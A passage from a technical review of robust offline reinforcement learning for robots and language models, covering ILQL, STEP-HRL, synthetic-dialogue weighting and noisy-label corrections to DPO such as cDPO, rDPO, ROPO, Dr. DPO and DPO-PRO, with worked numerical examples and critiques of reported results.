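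Real deployments often involve several changes at once, so Chen and colleagues tested RORL and ATLA-SA-PPO, their strongest offline and online methods, on combined shifts. In Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, added noise to the motors, pushed the robot, and delayed its actions by one or two control steps. Under the combined shifts, both algorithms scored less than half of what they did without disturbances. Of the shifts tested individually, changes in the dynamics lowered scores the most. In the walking task, delays alone lowered the score by about two thirds, because an action that comes too late makes a balancing robot fall. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter.

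The library's settings also suggest that training against a worst case often does not help. RAMBO, another offline method, trains its model of the environment to make the policy's outcomes worse, and a weight controls how strongly it does so. On Walker2d this weight is zero, so RAMBO ran without this adversarial training. The HalfCheetah settings likewise turn off RORL's penalty for disagreement at nearby states. A benchmark result listed under a robust method may therefore have been produced with little of the mechanism that makes the method robust.

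The size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates. They trained a large robot-control model, which turns camera images into movements, on recorded demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance when gravity changed, but only 33% when the images were blurry. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while changes in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. An uncertainty set with one radius for all changes to the image would have to include harmless brightness changes of the same size to include the blur.

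## Implicit Q-learning for language models

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) adapted IQL to text as implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Their experiments tested whether a language model can learn good behaviour from mediocre or inconsistent text, which is a different problem from data corruption and from deployment shift.

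### Tokens as actions

In ILQL, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the state is all the text so far. A special end-of-turn token passes the conversation to the other speaker. ILQL uses the full history because the latest message rarely contains everything relevant, such as what a customer has already tried.

The value network is GPT-2 small, a language model far smaller than current ones, with three small networks called heads on top. Two Q heads estimate the value of each possible next token, and a V head estimates the value of the text so far. The losses are those of IQL, summed over all the tokens in a recorded sequence, and training uses the lower of the two Q-values. A second GPT-2, the behaviour model π_β, learns to imitate the dataset by ordinary fine-tuning. A third GPT-2 is a slowly updated copy of the value network, which keeps the targets stable. Training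 takes about twice as long as standard fine-tuning.

IQL would now train a policy by weighted imitation. Snell and colleagues found this somewhat unstable with language models, probably because the exponential weights make the gradients vary widely. ILQL instead leaves π_β as it is and shifts its probabilities during generation. For a history h and a candidate token a,

π(a|h) ∝ π_β(a|h) · exp(β(Q(h,a) − V(h))).

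This is the policy that IQL is trained to imitate, computed directly. V(h) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. It affects the generated text only through the training of Q.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model asks questions about a hidden image and loses points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no". No reward in this task is positive. The model is about to start a question, with V = −5.5 and β = 1.

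| Token | π_β | Q | Q − V | π_β · exp(Q − V) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is | 0.700 | −6 | −0.5 | 0.42 | 16% |
| What | 0.299 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 18% |
| Purple | 0.001 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.81 | 66% |

"What" correctly rises relative to "Is", but "Purple" rises above both. No recorded question starts with "Purple", so its Q-value never had a training target, and the network happens to output 2, an impossible value. IQL avoids this problem during training by never evaluating unrecorded actions, but ILQL evaluates them every time it generates a token.

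Snell and colleagues therefore add a conservatism loss, adapted from CQL:

−α · log[exp(Q(h,a)) / Σ exp(Q(h,a'))].

Here a is the recorded token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the usual next-token prediction loss applied to Q-values, and it raises the recorded token's value relative to all others. If this lowers the value of "Purple" to −8, its probability falls to about 0.01%, while "Is" gets 46% and "What" 54%. At β = 4, "What" would get 96%. A small α, below 1, typically worked well. Discarding improbable tokens before sampling often worked too, but needed more tuning.

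### Results on mediocre and noisy text

The example follows one of the paper's tests. In Visual Dialogue, the model loses one point after each turn if the conversation so far is not enough to predict the image accurately. A second version of the reward takes off two more points whenever the other speaker says "yes" or "no", and a third also penalises replies such as "I can't tell". The table compares ILQL with three simpler methods, including single-step RL, which estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it once, and filtered fine-tuning, which imitates only the better dialogues.

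| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

The recorded dialogues were already nearly optimal for the original reward, so ILQL gained nothing. It outperformed the other methods when the penalties made the same dialogues poor examples. With the yes/no penalty, a Decision Transformer scored −6.70 and a token-level CQL −7.32. Replacing ILQL's shifted probabilities with IQL's weighted imitation reduced its score only to −5.96, but made it much more sensitive to the settings, with a standard deviation across settings of 2.82 instead of 0.46.

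The experiment closest to a noise test used four million Reddit comments. The reward was 10 for a comment with a positive number of upvotes and 0 otherwise. Real votes are inconsistent, so Snell and colleagues also trained on votes predicted by a classifier, which always gives the same prediction for the same comment. The classifier scored the generated comments in both cases. ILQL scored 10.0 with predicted votes and 9.83 with real ones, while single-step RL fell from 10.0 to 6.23. Filtered fine-tuning scored 7.06 with real votes.

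Snell and colleagues attribute ILQL's result to offline RL's robustness to randomness. A squared-error fit averages out disagreement between voters but does not remove a bias they share, so if voters tend to upvote rude comments, those comments still get a higher average reward. The ILQL models trained on upvotes scored −5.00 on a separate toxicity test, with no variation, so the filter must have rated every sampled comment as moderately toxic. Unlike in the robot benchmark, the share of wrong labels is also unknown.

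### Whole steps as actions

In the 2022 experiments, utterance-level ILQL scored lower than token-level ILQL. It also generated text about four times more slowly, because it had to sample several complete replies and rank them by their Q-values.

Later work on language model agents nevertheless moved to larger actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced STEP-HRL, in which an action is a complete output, such as a command to open a drawer. One reason is the distance between an action and its reward. A household task in the paper takes 29 steps. If each command has ten tokens, a reward at the end passes back through 290 token values instead of 29 step values. At γ = 0.99, about 5% of the reward reaches the first token, compared with 75% for the first step. Setting γ to 1 would remove the discounting,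 but every additional value estimate could still introduce an error. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also estimates advantages for whole steps because sparse rewards make it hard to tell which actions deserve credit, though its method trains online.

STEP-HRL avoids the slow sampling of the earlier utterance-level method by returning to IQL's weighted imitation. A single language model chooses the next subtask, chooses the commands that carry it out, and keeps a short written summary of progress. The command policy receives only the subtask, the summary and the latest observation, not the full history. Each of these three roles has its own Q and V heads, which take the model's internal representation of the final token as input.

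Training starts by imitating expert demonstrations. The resulting model then collects more trajectories, including failures, and IQL trains on these together with the demonstrations. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and an expectile of τ = 0.9 worked better than lower values. The table gives scores on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. GLIDER is an earlier offline method that also divides tasks into subtasks but gives its policies the full history.

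| Model | ScienceWorld, GLIDER | ScienceWorld, STEP-HRL | ALFWorld, GLIDER | ALFWorld, STEP-HRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 58.5 | 74.1 | 70.9 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 97.8 |

Zhen and colleagues report that their imitation stage alone outperforms the earlier methods, so IQL is not the main reason for this lead. IQL still helped on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, where removing it lowered the scores.

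Most of the additional trajectories accurately record poor behaviour, but this design can also create false records. If the model marks a subtask as finished too early, the critic learns from a wrong transition, which Zhen and colleagues list as a limitation. A summary that omits or misstates an event would also put a false state into the data. Zhen and colleagues did not measure how often either error happens.

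### ILQL with partly invented dialogues

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, May 2026) compared ILQL with Monte Carlo regression, which fits Q to the rewards that actually followed in the same dialogue and so needs no Bellman target. The paper too defines an action as a complete utterance. The tasks were Twenty Questions, selling a car, and WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated shop for a product.

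They enlarged the data by keeping the opening of each real dialogue and having the language model write the rest, including the replies of the buyer or the shop. The real buyer or shop might have replied differently, so some of these transitions probably show false consequences of actions. This makes the experiment relevant to dynamics corruption, although nobody counted the false replies.

The BOOST method learns a weight for each trajectory. It trains the model on the weighted data, checks the loss on a small set of real validation dialogues, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In the table, "little" data means 2.5% to 30% of the full training set, depending on the task. The car and Twenty Questions tests used GPT-2.

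| Task and amount of data | Monte Carlo: real | + synthetic | BOOST | ILQL: real | + synthetic | BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen-3.5-9B, little | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B, little | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Car, little | 26.7 | 31.1 | 40.9 | 27.2 | 25.9 | 34.9 |
| Twenty Questions, little | 1.01 | 1.01 | 3.46 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
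| WebShop, Llama-3-8B, full | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Car, full | 32.3 | 35.1 | 41.4 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| Twenty Questions, full | 2.22 | 2.19 | 3.48 | 2.60 | 2.04 | 5.83 |

Unweighted synthetic dialogues lowered ILQL's score in five of the seven settings (four according to the paper's text) and Monte Carlo's in three. Each of ILQL's losses is only about one to two standard errors, so none is strong evidence on its own. The pattern may arise because errors from invented replies spread through V(s'). In ILQL, an invented reply could change the targets of real dialogues that lead to similar states, whereas in Monte Carlo regression it changes only the targets of its own dialogue. Verma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

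BOOST raised ILQL's score above the real-data result in all seven settings, but better weights may not be the only reason. The test tasks come from categories missing from the training data, such as other car brands, and the validation dialogues come from the test categories. BOOST also trains the policy directly on the validation dialogues, while the unweighted methods are not trained on them at all. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of protecting against bad data from the effect of adapting to new tasks.

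ScaleBiO is a fairer comparison because it uses the same validation data as BOOST but learns only one weight for all real dialogues and one for all synthetic ones. With ILQL and little data, BOOST scored 0.38 to ScaleBiO's 0.33 on WebShop with Llama, 34.9 to 29.1 on the car task, and 0.53 to 0.51 on Twenty Questions. Weighting individual trajectories clearly helped on the first two tasks.

On real data alone, ILQL beat Monte Carlo regression in five of the seven settings, but with BOOST it lost in six. The results therefore do not establish that ILQL is the better way to learn values.

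Some offline methods for mathematical reasoning have no value function. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole solution as one action with a reward of +1 or −1. Correct and incorrect solutions share many steps, so training against the incorrect ones can also suppress tokens that correct solutions need. The paper's method, FPA, estimates how training will change the model and reduces the penalty on an incorrect solution before its probability has collapsed. With Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA averaged 51.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for the same training without this estimate and 47.9% for direct preference optimisation. The main comparison does not include ILQL, so it does not show whether learned values would help on these problems.

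### Tests of robust value learning on language models

The closest test of RIQL's ideas on a language model uses online training. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) adds a robust value network to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online method. Three heads each estimate 200 quantiles of the future reward with a Huber loss, much as TRACER does, and DVPO averages their estimates. Further loss terms compress the low end of the distribution and widen the high end.

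The training rewards contained natural errors. For mathematics and science, the reference answer was the majority vote of five answers from the original model, Qwen3-8B, so a common mistake could be rewarded as correct. After training on mathematics, DVPO averaged 39.7% on seven mathematics and science tests, and PPO averaged 34.7%. More than half of that gain came from AIME24, a competition with only 30 problems. After training on science, DVPO averaged 39.6% and PPO averaged 37.3%.

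These results give little evidence about the effect of the Huber loss or the ensemble, because the paper does not remove either one. A version trained on science without controlling the ends of the distribution averaged 36.4%, below plain PPO, so in this test the quantile heads and the Huber loss were not enough on their own to produce the gain. A PPO variant that took the lowest of several value estimates did better than PPO after training on mathematics (36.0%) but worse after training on science (36.2%).

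Related papers change the value function in other ways. *VRPO* (2025) trains it to filter out reward noise with the help of a frozen language model. *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces DVPO's separate quantiles with a network that gradually transforms random noise into samples of the future reward, and reports better results than PPO under noisy rewards. *Stop Regressing* (2024) compares squared error with a classification loss in offline Q-learning on Wordle games, but that data contains poor play rather than altered records.

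None of these papers trains a language model with RIQL or adds RIQL's Huber loss and quantile ensemble to ILQL, so we can only judge from how these techniques work whether they would protect offline training on text.

### Which parts of RIQL have a counterpart in text

The Huber loss is also useful for language models when a few value targets are far from the rest, which could happen when an invented reply leads to a conversation that the value network has never seen. It is less useful against wrong success labels. If rewards are 0 or 1 and values stay in the same range, no error exceeds 1, so a Huber loss with δ = 1 is just half the squared error. A smaller δ limits the influence of wrong labels, but also of true successes. At δ = 0.1, replies that succeed 10% and 40% of the time get values of about 0.01 and 0.07.

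RIQL's quantile ensemble could carry over more directly. ILQL uses the lower of two Q-values, the rule that drove IQL's values down on Hopper when next states were corrupted. Replacing that minimum with a quantile of five heads would be a small change to the code. But ILQL's heads share one transformer, while RIQL trains separate networks. An error in the shared representation can skew all the heads' estimates in the same way, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a value is right. Averaging the heads, as DVPO does, gives less protection against a single extreme estimate than a median would.

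Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's robustness mainly to weighted imitation, which STEP-HRL uses but ILQL does not. ILQL's behaviour model never uses rewards, so wrong rewards can't damage it, and a user who distrusts the rewards can lower β without retraining. But the behaviour model gives every recorded token equal weight, so it also learns to reproduce false text. The conservatism loss doesn't help, because it raises the values of recorded tokens whether or not the records are sound.

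State normalisation has no counterpart in text, because tokens are discrete symbols with no mean or standard deviation. The robot benchmark's small random shifts don't exist in text either. A slightly wrong joint angle still describes almost the same posture, but losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a message. False states in text are more likely to be missing turns, messages attributed to the wrong speaker, or inaccurate summaries. Robust Decision Transformer's embedding dropout could be applied to a language model, which also uses embeddings, but the paper tested it only on simulated robots.

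## Wrong labels in preference data for language models

ILQL and its successors learn from text with numerical rewards, but much of the training data for language models consists of preference pairs, two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on these pairs without a separate reward model. Marking the worse answer as better is a form of data corruption. Some proposed remedies borrow from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which is usually used to prepare for deployment shift. Preparing for shift can require treating the same data in the opposite way from protecting against wrong labels.

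### From comparisons to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y). The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the response with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either response (50%). Raters can therefore disagree about a pair without anyone making a mistake.

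Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how the DPO loss follows from this model. Training on human feedback usually aims for a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, normally the model that training starts from. If β is the strength of the KL penalty for moving away, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

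where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy that IQL imitates has the same form, with the recorded behaviour in place of the reference model. (β works the other way round here, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference.) Solving this formula for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and Z(x) cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt. The reward gap therefore equals the margin

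m = β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)],

where y_w is the answer with the better mark and y_l the other one. DPO makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by reducing

−log σ(m).

The loss is 0.69 at the starting margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

DPO can be seen as offline RL with a single decision, where the action is the whole answer and no next state follows. It has no Bellman targets, so a wrong label can't spread from one value estimate to another the way a false next state can in IQL. A wrong label affects other pairs only because the same network has to fit them all. Coverage still matters, because the dataset compares only the answers sampled for it.

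### What one flipped label does to the gradient

For each pair, a gradient step makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely, with a weight of σ(−m). The weight is small when the model already ranks the two answers as the label does, and large when it ranks them the other way. If the model prefers the better answer by a margin of 2, a correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.12. Swapping the label changes the margin to −2 and the weight to 0.88, so the mislabeled pair pushes the model in the wrong direction with 7.4 times the weight of the correct one.

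With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the two pushes balance where

0.8 · σ(−m) = 0.2 · σ(m),

which gives m = ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose there are many similar pairs and everyone truly prefers the same answer. With clean labels the margin would keep growing, but now it stops at 1.39, and the model learns a preference of 80%. It still ranks the answers correctly.

### Two corrections for a flip rate ε

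Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. If L(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary loss, cDPO mixes the losses for the two possible orderings:

(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, published in March 2024, subtract the second loss instead and rescale the result. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

[(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

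For a margin of 2 and ε = 0.2, the cDPO loss is 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127, or about 0.53. The rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6, or about −0.54. A negative loss looks odd, but the average over possible labels comes out right. If the label is flipped, the margin is −2 and the rDPO loss is 2.79. The average is

0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.127,

exactly the DPO loss for the correct label. The same average for cDPO is 0.77.

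Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, of the two corrections, cDPO always subtracts ε from DPO's gradient weight and rDPO always adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. The table gives the weights for a pair whose better answer leads by a margin of 2, with ε = 0.2.

| Method | Correct label | Flipped label | Average push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
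| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |

The last value, 0.12, is what DPO would give with clean labels. But rDPO reaches it by updating more strongly on every pair, including the flipped ones, and it relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. RIQL's Huber loss instead limits the influence of large errors.

The two losses also differ in where training on a single pair would stop. The cDPO loss has its minimum where σ(m) = 1 − ε, at a margin of 1.39 for ε = 0.2. The rDPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling by about a third of a unit for each unit of margin. This matters when a large network memorises pairs one by one, because it can then raise the margin of every pair, including the flipped ones. cDPO stops this increase at 1.39, while rDPO does not limit it. If similar pairs share a margin instead, cDPO further weakens a preference that the flips have already weakened. In the example where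 everyone agrees, DPO settles at 80% and cDPO at only 68%, while rDPO's margin keeps growing, as DPO's would with clean labels.

### What rDPO's guarantee needs

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d fixed features. If the n pairs in the data cover all directions of the feature space, the loss of reward compared with the best policy is at most of the order

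√κ / (1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

apart from factors that depend on β and the range of margins. The constant κ grows when the reference model's answers cover some direction only thinly. To reach the same bound as DPO on clean data, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. More data does remove the error here, unlike in the ε-contamination model, because random flips average out and deliberate ones need not. For neural networks, the bound contains a further term that more data does not remove.

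The proof assumes that the user knows ε. An error in ε has a simple effect when many raters judge similar pairs. If a share q of the recorded labels favours an answer, rDPO aims for a preference of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Overestimating the flip rate makes the model overconfident. Suppose 70% of people prefer the answer and 10% of labels are flipped, so q is 66%. Setting ε to 0.1 recovers the 70%, but setting it to 0.3 gives 90%. Setting it to 0.4 gives 130%, which is impossible, and the margin then grows without limit.

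Flip rates are not known in practice, and comparisons alone cannot determine them. A 68% majority may reflect a true preference of 68% and no errors, or a true preference of 80% and a flip rate of 20%. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore tune ε. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and found 0.1 best. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates of more than 25% noise in the same dataset. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites 20% to 40% across various datasets, whether people or language models did the labelling. These figures are compatible if part of the "noise" is disagreement over responses of similar quality, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for.

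### The experiments of 2024

The first tests of rDPO used GPT-2 large and Llama-2-7B, which are far weaker than current models. In one test, the model had to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the experimenters knew the correct label of every pair. They discarded pairs whose completions had similar rewards, trained on 10,000 pairs and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 steps, DPO had an average reward of 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. DPO trained on clean data also reached 0.99.

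Chowdhury and colleagues also applied the corrections when training a separate reward model, followed by PPO. The average reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with the conservative one and 0.94 with the robust one. The conservative correction thus helped here, although it had hurt in direct training.

On HH, where the true flip rate is unknown, the experimenters used another language model as judge and measured how much each method raised the win rate over the starting model. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for cDPO and 51.2% for rDPO. The methods differed less with GPT-2 large, where the improvements were 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%. The film review test is the most favourable one possible for rDPO, because the flips were random and independent and the experimenters knew their rate.

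### ROPO: removing suspect pairs

ROPO does not need the flip rate. It alternates between training with a modified loss and discarding the pairs with the highest losses, which were 20% of the data in the main experiments.

The modified loss adds a second term, σ(−m), to DPO's. This term never exceeds 1, however strongly the model disagrees with a label. A setting α controls its share, and the resulting gradient weight is

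4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m)).

| Margin | DPO weight | ROPO weight, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

ROPO therefore learns most from pairs where the model has little preference for either response. When the model's preference strongly contradicts the label, the weight levels off at about a quarter, whereas the error-based weights in Robust Decision Transformer fall to almost zero.

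Discarding a pair also discards its prompt, which may be important. ROPO therefore has the model write new answers to each such prompt and pairs each one with each of the two original answers, treating the original as better. It adds only the new pair with the lowest loss to the data.

In a test with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss (the top fifth) had wrong labels, compared with 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO's loss. ROPO therefore finds wrong labels much better than DPO, but 40% of the pairs it would remove are labeled correctly.

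The table gives win rates against fixed reference answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Data and model | DPO, no flips | DPO, 40% | rDPO, no flips | rDPO, 40% | ROPO, no flips | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6 | 82.7 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | 60.5 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| TL;DR, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
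| TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 35.2 | 54.8 | 46.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

ROPO also did best when no labels were deliberately flipped, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original data contain many wrong labels. They may be right, but ROPO also trains on newly generated pairs, which could help even if every label were correct. With flipped labels, ROPO kept improving after its first pass through the TL;DR dataset, while DPO generally got worse, as one would expect if it was memorising the errors.

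The paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but its ablation on UltraFeedback contradicts this. With 40% of the labels flipped, changing the loss raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and then adding new answers lowered it slightly to 87.7%. Without added flips, the modified loss alone did worse than DPO, with a win rate of 89.2% against 90.6%.

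Liang and colleagues prove that the bounded term's optimum does not depend on the flip rate, as long as this rate is below one half, because the model learns a 100% preference for whichever answer the majority prefers. It does this even when people genuinely disagree, for example when they are split 60–40. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its less extreme preferences might prevent discrimination against minorities.

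### Dr. DPO gives high-loss pairs less weight

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present their method, Dr. DPO, as a form of DRO. Its loss is

−β' · log(average of σ(m)^(1/β')),

where the average is over the pairs in the dataset and β' is a second setting, with a default of 1. The gradient of this loss is DPO's gradient with an additional weight on each pair:

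w = σ(m)^(1/β') / (average of σ(m)^(1/β')).

A pair to which the model assigns low probability has a low σ(m), so it gets less weight. Standard DRO gives such pairs more weight, because it looks for the nearby distribution with the highest loss. Under a KL penalty, its weights are proportional to exp(loss/β') instead of exp(−loss/β'). Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with two pairs whose losses are 0.1 and 1.0. The table adds the worst-case weights for comparison.

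| β' | Dr. DPO, loss 0.1 | Dr. DPO, loss 1.0 | Worst case, loss 0.1 | Worst case, loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The paper describes Dr. DPO as optimising for the worst case, but its objective maximises the log-likelihood over nearby distributions, which selects the most favourable one. The same confusion affects one of its theorems, which bounds the loss on a nearby distribution by Dr. DPO's own loss plus a term that vanishes with more data. The bound can't hold for all nearby distributions, because the original dataset is one of them. Its average loss in the example is 0.55, while Dr. DPO's loss at β' = 1 is 0.45.

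The weighting nevertheless makes sense for wrong labels. At β' = 1, the additional weight and DPO's own weight multiply to σ(m) · σ(−m), which is the same for margins of 2 and −2. A flipped pair with a margin of −2 then gets the same gradient weight as a correct pair with a margin of 2, whereas DPO alone would give it 7.4 times as much. Minimising Dr. DPO's loss at this setting also maximises the average of σ(m), as does minimising ROPO's bounded term. Dr. DPO therefore has the same optimum as that term, although the two methods are derived differently, and it also tends to turn a majority among the labels into a certain prediction.

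Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH with Pythia-2.8B. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the trained model's ranking matches the label.

| Flipped labels | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate method at every flip rate, but its accuracy still fell as more labels were flipped. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% with 40% of the labels flipped, while its accuracy fell by seven points. There is no obvious reason why flipping labels would improve the answers, so differences of a few points in this win rate mean little. The best β' was lower when more labels were wrong, so Dr. DPO's best setting still depends on the flip rate, even though the method does not take that rate as an input.

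### When the high-loss pairs are right

A label with a high loss may be correct, for instance because it comes from someone with unusual preferences. Similarly, the rare actions that Robust Decision Transformer may overwrite may be correct.

Suppose that 90% of the labels favour brief answers and 10% favour detailed ones. DPO settles at a margin of 2.2 in favour of brief answers, where the loss is 0.11 on each brief-answer pair and 2.30 on each detailed-answer pair. At β' = 1, Dr. DPO gives the detailed-answer pairs about 1% of the total weight, while the worst-case weights give them 50%.

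If the 10% of pairs are mislabeled, Dr. DPO's weights are nearly right because it almost ignores these pairs, while the worst-case method gives the errors half the influence. If the pairs instead come from a group that will make up half of the users after deployment, the worst-case weights are exactly right, and Dr. DPO discards almost all the evidence about what this group wants. Resisting wrong labels and preparing for a changed population can therefore require opposite weightings of the same pairs. The losses don't show which case applies, so choosing between the methods requires outside information, such as who the raters were or a second opinion on the pairs in question.

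Group-robust preference optimisation (GRPO, an abbreviation it shares with an unrelated online training method) uses such information. According to the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, it minimises the loss of the group whose preferences the model currently fits least well. If a large group has an average loss of 0.3 and a small one 1.2, the small group determines the objective, however few pairs it contributed. Because the method averages losses within each group, a single wrong label has little effect in a group with many pairs.

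The conflict remains when one group's labels are less reliable. Suppose two groups have identical, unanimous preferences, but 5% of the labels are wrong in one and 20% in the other. Even a model that has learned the correct probabilities has an average loss of 0.20 on the first group and 0.50 on the second. The objective would keep favouring the second group, although it has no distinct preferences to protect.

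### DPO-PRO: a worst case for the labels only

Kim, Verma and colleagues argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2025) that ordinary DRO makes training too cautious because it lets the adversary put weight on highly unlikely prompts and answers. Their method, DPO-PRO, applies DRO only to the preference probabilities and leaves the prompts and answers as they are.

It needs a probability q for each pair that y₁ is better than y₂, for instance the share of votes from several raters or repeated verdicts from a language model. The adversary may replace q with any p for which

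(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the size of the allowed change. The worst choice moves q by √(ρ · q(1 − q)) against the answer that the model favours, without going below 0 or above 1. This takes one line of arithmetic for each pair, so DPO-PRO adds almost no computation.

With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the worst case is 0.81, and the model's best margin falls from 2.20 to about 1.42. With q = 0.6, the adversary can choose anything from 0.45 to 0.75. This range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the adversary can always make the answer the model favours the less likely one to be preferred, and the model's best choice is a margin of 0. At this ρ, the best margin is also 0 for all other q between about 0.35 and 0.65. DPO-PRO therefore reduces confidence, as conservative DPO does, but mostly where the raters disagree. It also keeps the total weight of every pair the same, so it does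 not have to choose between favouring and neglecting pairs with high losses.

The method gives no protection when each pair has a single label, which is the most common kind of data. In that case q is 0 or 1, the permitted change is zero, and the loss is identical to DPO's. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, which brings back the problem of choosing ε.

They tested DPO-PRO with Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and took the true probabilities q\* from a reward model. The training probabilities were

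q = (1 − α) · q\* + α · (1 − q\*),

with α at 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The table gives win rates according to the reward model.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

At α = 0.3, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat every version of DPO-PRO, on the measures based on the reward model and according to a language model judge. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that DPO-PRO outperforms the baselines on the reward model measures at all noise levels.

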